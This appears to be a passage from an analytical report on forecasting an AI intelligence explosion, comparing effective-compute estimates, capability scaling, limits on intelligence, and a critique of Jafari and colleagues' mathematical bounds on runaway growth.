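Davidson and colleagues combined their estimates for software, chip technology and chip production. They estimated that effective compute could rise by about 24 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth, and by 33 with all the Sun's energy. Each of the three estimates depends on choices examined in earlier sections, and the right-hand column shows the results of more cautious choices.

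| Source of growth | Davidson and colleagues | More cautious choices |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 13 orders of magnitude | 9 |
| Chip technology | 6 | 2.3 |
| Chip production with energy captured on Earth | 5 | 3.7 |
| **Total on Earth** | **24** | **15** |
| The rest of the Sun's energy | 9 | not counted |

Their software figure is the midpoint of a range from 9 to 17 orders of magnitude. They assume that human-level AI takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train, five orders of magnitude more than a brain uses in learning, and that software could become 4 to 12 orders of magnitude more efficient than the brain. The cautious column uses the midpoint of Davidson and Houlden's later range, adjusted for an AI that takes only 10²⁶ FLOP to train. It also assumes conventional chips and solar panels on only a tenth of the land.

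The two totals for Earth differ by a factor of a billion, but both are consistent with the laws of physics. More than half of the larger total comes from software, for which there is no physical formula.

Forethought also expresses such distances in years of progress at the recent pace, which is about tenfold a year. By this measure, 24 orders of magnitude are 24 years' worth of progress, however long they actually take. At 100 times the recent pace, they would take about three months, but not every part of the total could come that quickly. Software might advance several orders of magnitude within a year or two, while expanding the electricity supply 3,000-fold would take 12 years even if it doubled every year. The total is therefore a poor guide to the first few years of an explosion.

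### From computation to capability

Davidson and colleagues convert such a total into capability by counting every three orders of magnitude as one advance like that from GPT-2 to GPT-3. By this rule, 24 orders of magnitude would bring eight such advances and 33 would bring eleven. The rule is based on models that all learned largely from human writing, so it might not hold for systems that have already surpassed the people who produced that writing.

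Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, leave open how capabilities will grow with computation. Another decade of growth at the recent pace would multiply effective compute by 10¹⁰. At that pace, capabilities would increase at a steady rate if each new one took ten times as much computation as the last, and exponentially if they grew in proportion to computation. They consider either outcome possible, or anything in between.

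Forecasting is difficult partly because the same improvement can look small or large depending on the measure. Suppose every thousandfold rise in effective compute removes 30% of a system's errors. After eight such rises, about 6% of the errors remain. On an exam where the system used to score 90%, it now scores 99.4%, and progress seems to have levelled off. But if it used to make a mistake every 100 steps of a long task, it now makes one about every 1,700 steps and can finish projects that were previously out of reach.

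Hutter distinguishes between a speed explosion, in which computing resources grow very rapidly, and an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises far beyond the human level. If a simulated world ran a thousand times faster, its inhabitants would notice only that the outside world seemed to have slowed down. If only their minds ran faster, they could think longer about each observation and would probably make better decisions. But they would also receive less new information for each hour of thought, so the benefit might run out. A larger population might invent things faster, though Hutter sees no clear link between how many people take part in a decision and how intelligent it is.

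Growth in effective compute can likewise make AI faster or cheaper without making it smarter. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload could fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years, and millions of people could afford it.

Speed alone could still transform research. If a company's AI did ten years of ordinary research in a month, most forecasters would call that an intelligence explosion, even if human experts could have come up with every idea themselves. Hutter's distinction matters most for problems that people could not solve however long they worked.

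Intelligence may also have a maximum. Chess has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every line of play would take an enormous amount of computation. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. Hutter and the AI researcher Shane Legg also defined a general measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler ones more weight. The score cannot exceed 1, and no computer can reach the maximum. Hutter doubts that people are already close to it but cannot rule this out.

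Even vast amounts of computation would extend forecasts of chaotic systems only a little. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Halving the distance between the points in a global simulation takes about 16 times as much computation, because there are twice as many points in each of three dimensions and twice as many time steps. With 10^24 times as much computation, the spacing could shrink a millionfold, from 10 kilometres to one centimetre. If the initial error shrank by the same factor, the forecast would stay useful for another 20 doublings, or 40 days. Even this estimate is optimistic, because nobody could measure the air at every centimetre, and errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large storms.

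In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits but doubts that they meaningfully limit what AI can do. This seems right for most purposes. For example, an AI that cannot forecast rain three months ahead can still design better flood defences. Sotala also found no useful minimum for the time AI would take to become superhuman, and considers it plausible that AI systems could become major actors within days or weeks. But the lack of a proven minimum is only weak evidence that AI would develop that fast.

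### Turning power and bandwidth into bounds

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, try to derive bounds on AI's growth from quantities a data centre can measure. They write I for capability and assume that

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × φ(t)

Φ(I) describes how the rate of improvement depends on the capability already reached. φ(t) is the most that the hardware can contribute at time t, and it equals the smallest of three limits. The first is the number of bits the data centre could erase per second at the Landauer limit, using the power left after cooling and conversion losses, multiplied by σ, the most capability that a system can gain from each bit. The other two are the number of bits per second that can move through the memory and through the external connections, each also multiplied by σ.

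Their main theorem is that capability cannot become infinite by a given finite date if the hardware's total contribution up to that date is finite and the area under the curve 1/Φ is infinite. To prove it, they divide both sides of the inequality by Φ and add up the result over time. Reaching infinite capability would then take an infinite contribution from the hardware, which a finite power supply cannot provide.

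The theorem depends heavily on the second condition. If Φ(I) equals I, the area is infinite and the theorem applies. If Φ(I) equals I², the area is finite, and capability can reach infinity even if the data centre's power never increases. Jafari and colleagues write that they show when physical and engineering limits "alone guarantee no runaway", but the guarantee also depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next. Even when the theorem applies, it rules out only infinite growth, so capability could still double every day.

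The bound also needs a fixed value of σ, but the laws of physics don't determine one. Suppose a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP erases 10²⁹ bits and raises capability by one unit. At the Landauer limit, 100 megawatts could erase that many bits in three seconds, so the power bound would allow capability to rise that quickly. Today's Rubin chips would take about eight days. Memory bandwidth gives a tighter bound for a particular machine, but engineers can raise that bound by writing software that does more with each bit it fetches.

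Better software generally raises σ. If σ grew in proportion to capability, Φ = I would in effect become Φ = I², and the theorem would no longer apply. By holding σ fixed, Jafari and colleagues assume a limit on software efficiency, but that limit is a large part of what forecasters want to find out.

Their recommended scale for capability causes another problem. It measures, on a logarithmic scale, how far a system's errors on a set of tests are above the lowest possible level. If that lowest level is correct, the score has a finite maximum, whatever the hardware or software.

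Jafari and colleagues also propose a warning test. Operators would plot the rate of improvement against capability, both on logarithmic scales, and treat a slope above 1 as a possible sign of runaway growth. But the slope depends on where the capability scale starts, and they set zero at the capability level on an arbitrary reference date. Suppose capability starts at 1 and its rate of increase per year always equals its square, so that it would reach infinity after one year. If an operator sets zero at that starting level, the measured slope stays below 1 for the first six months, and the test gives no warning during that time.
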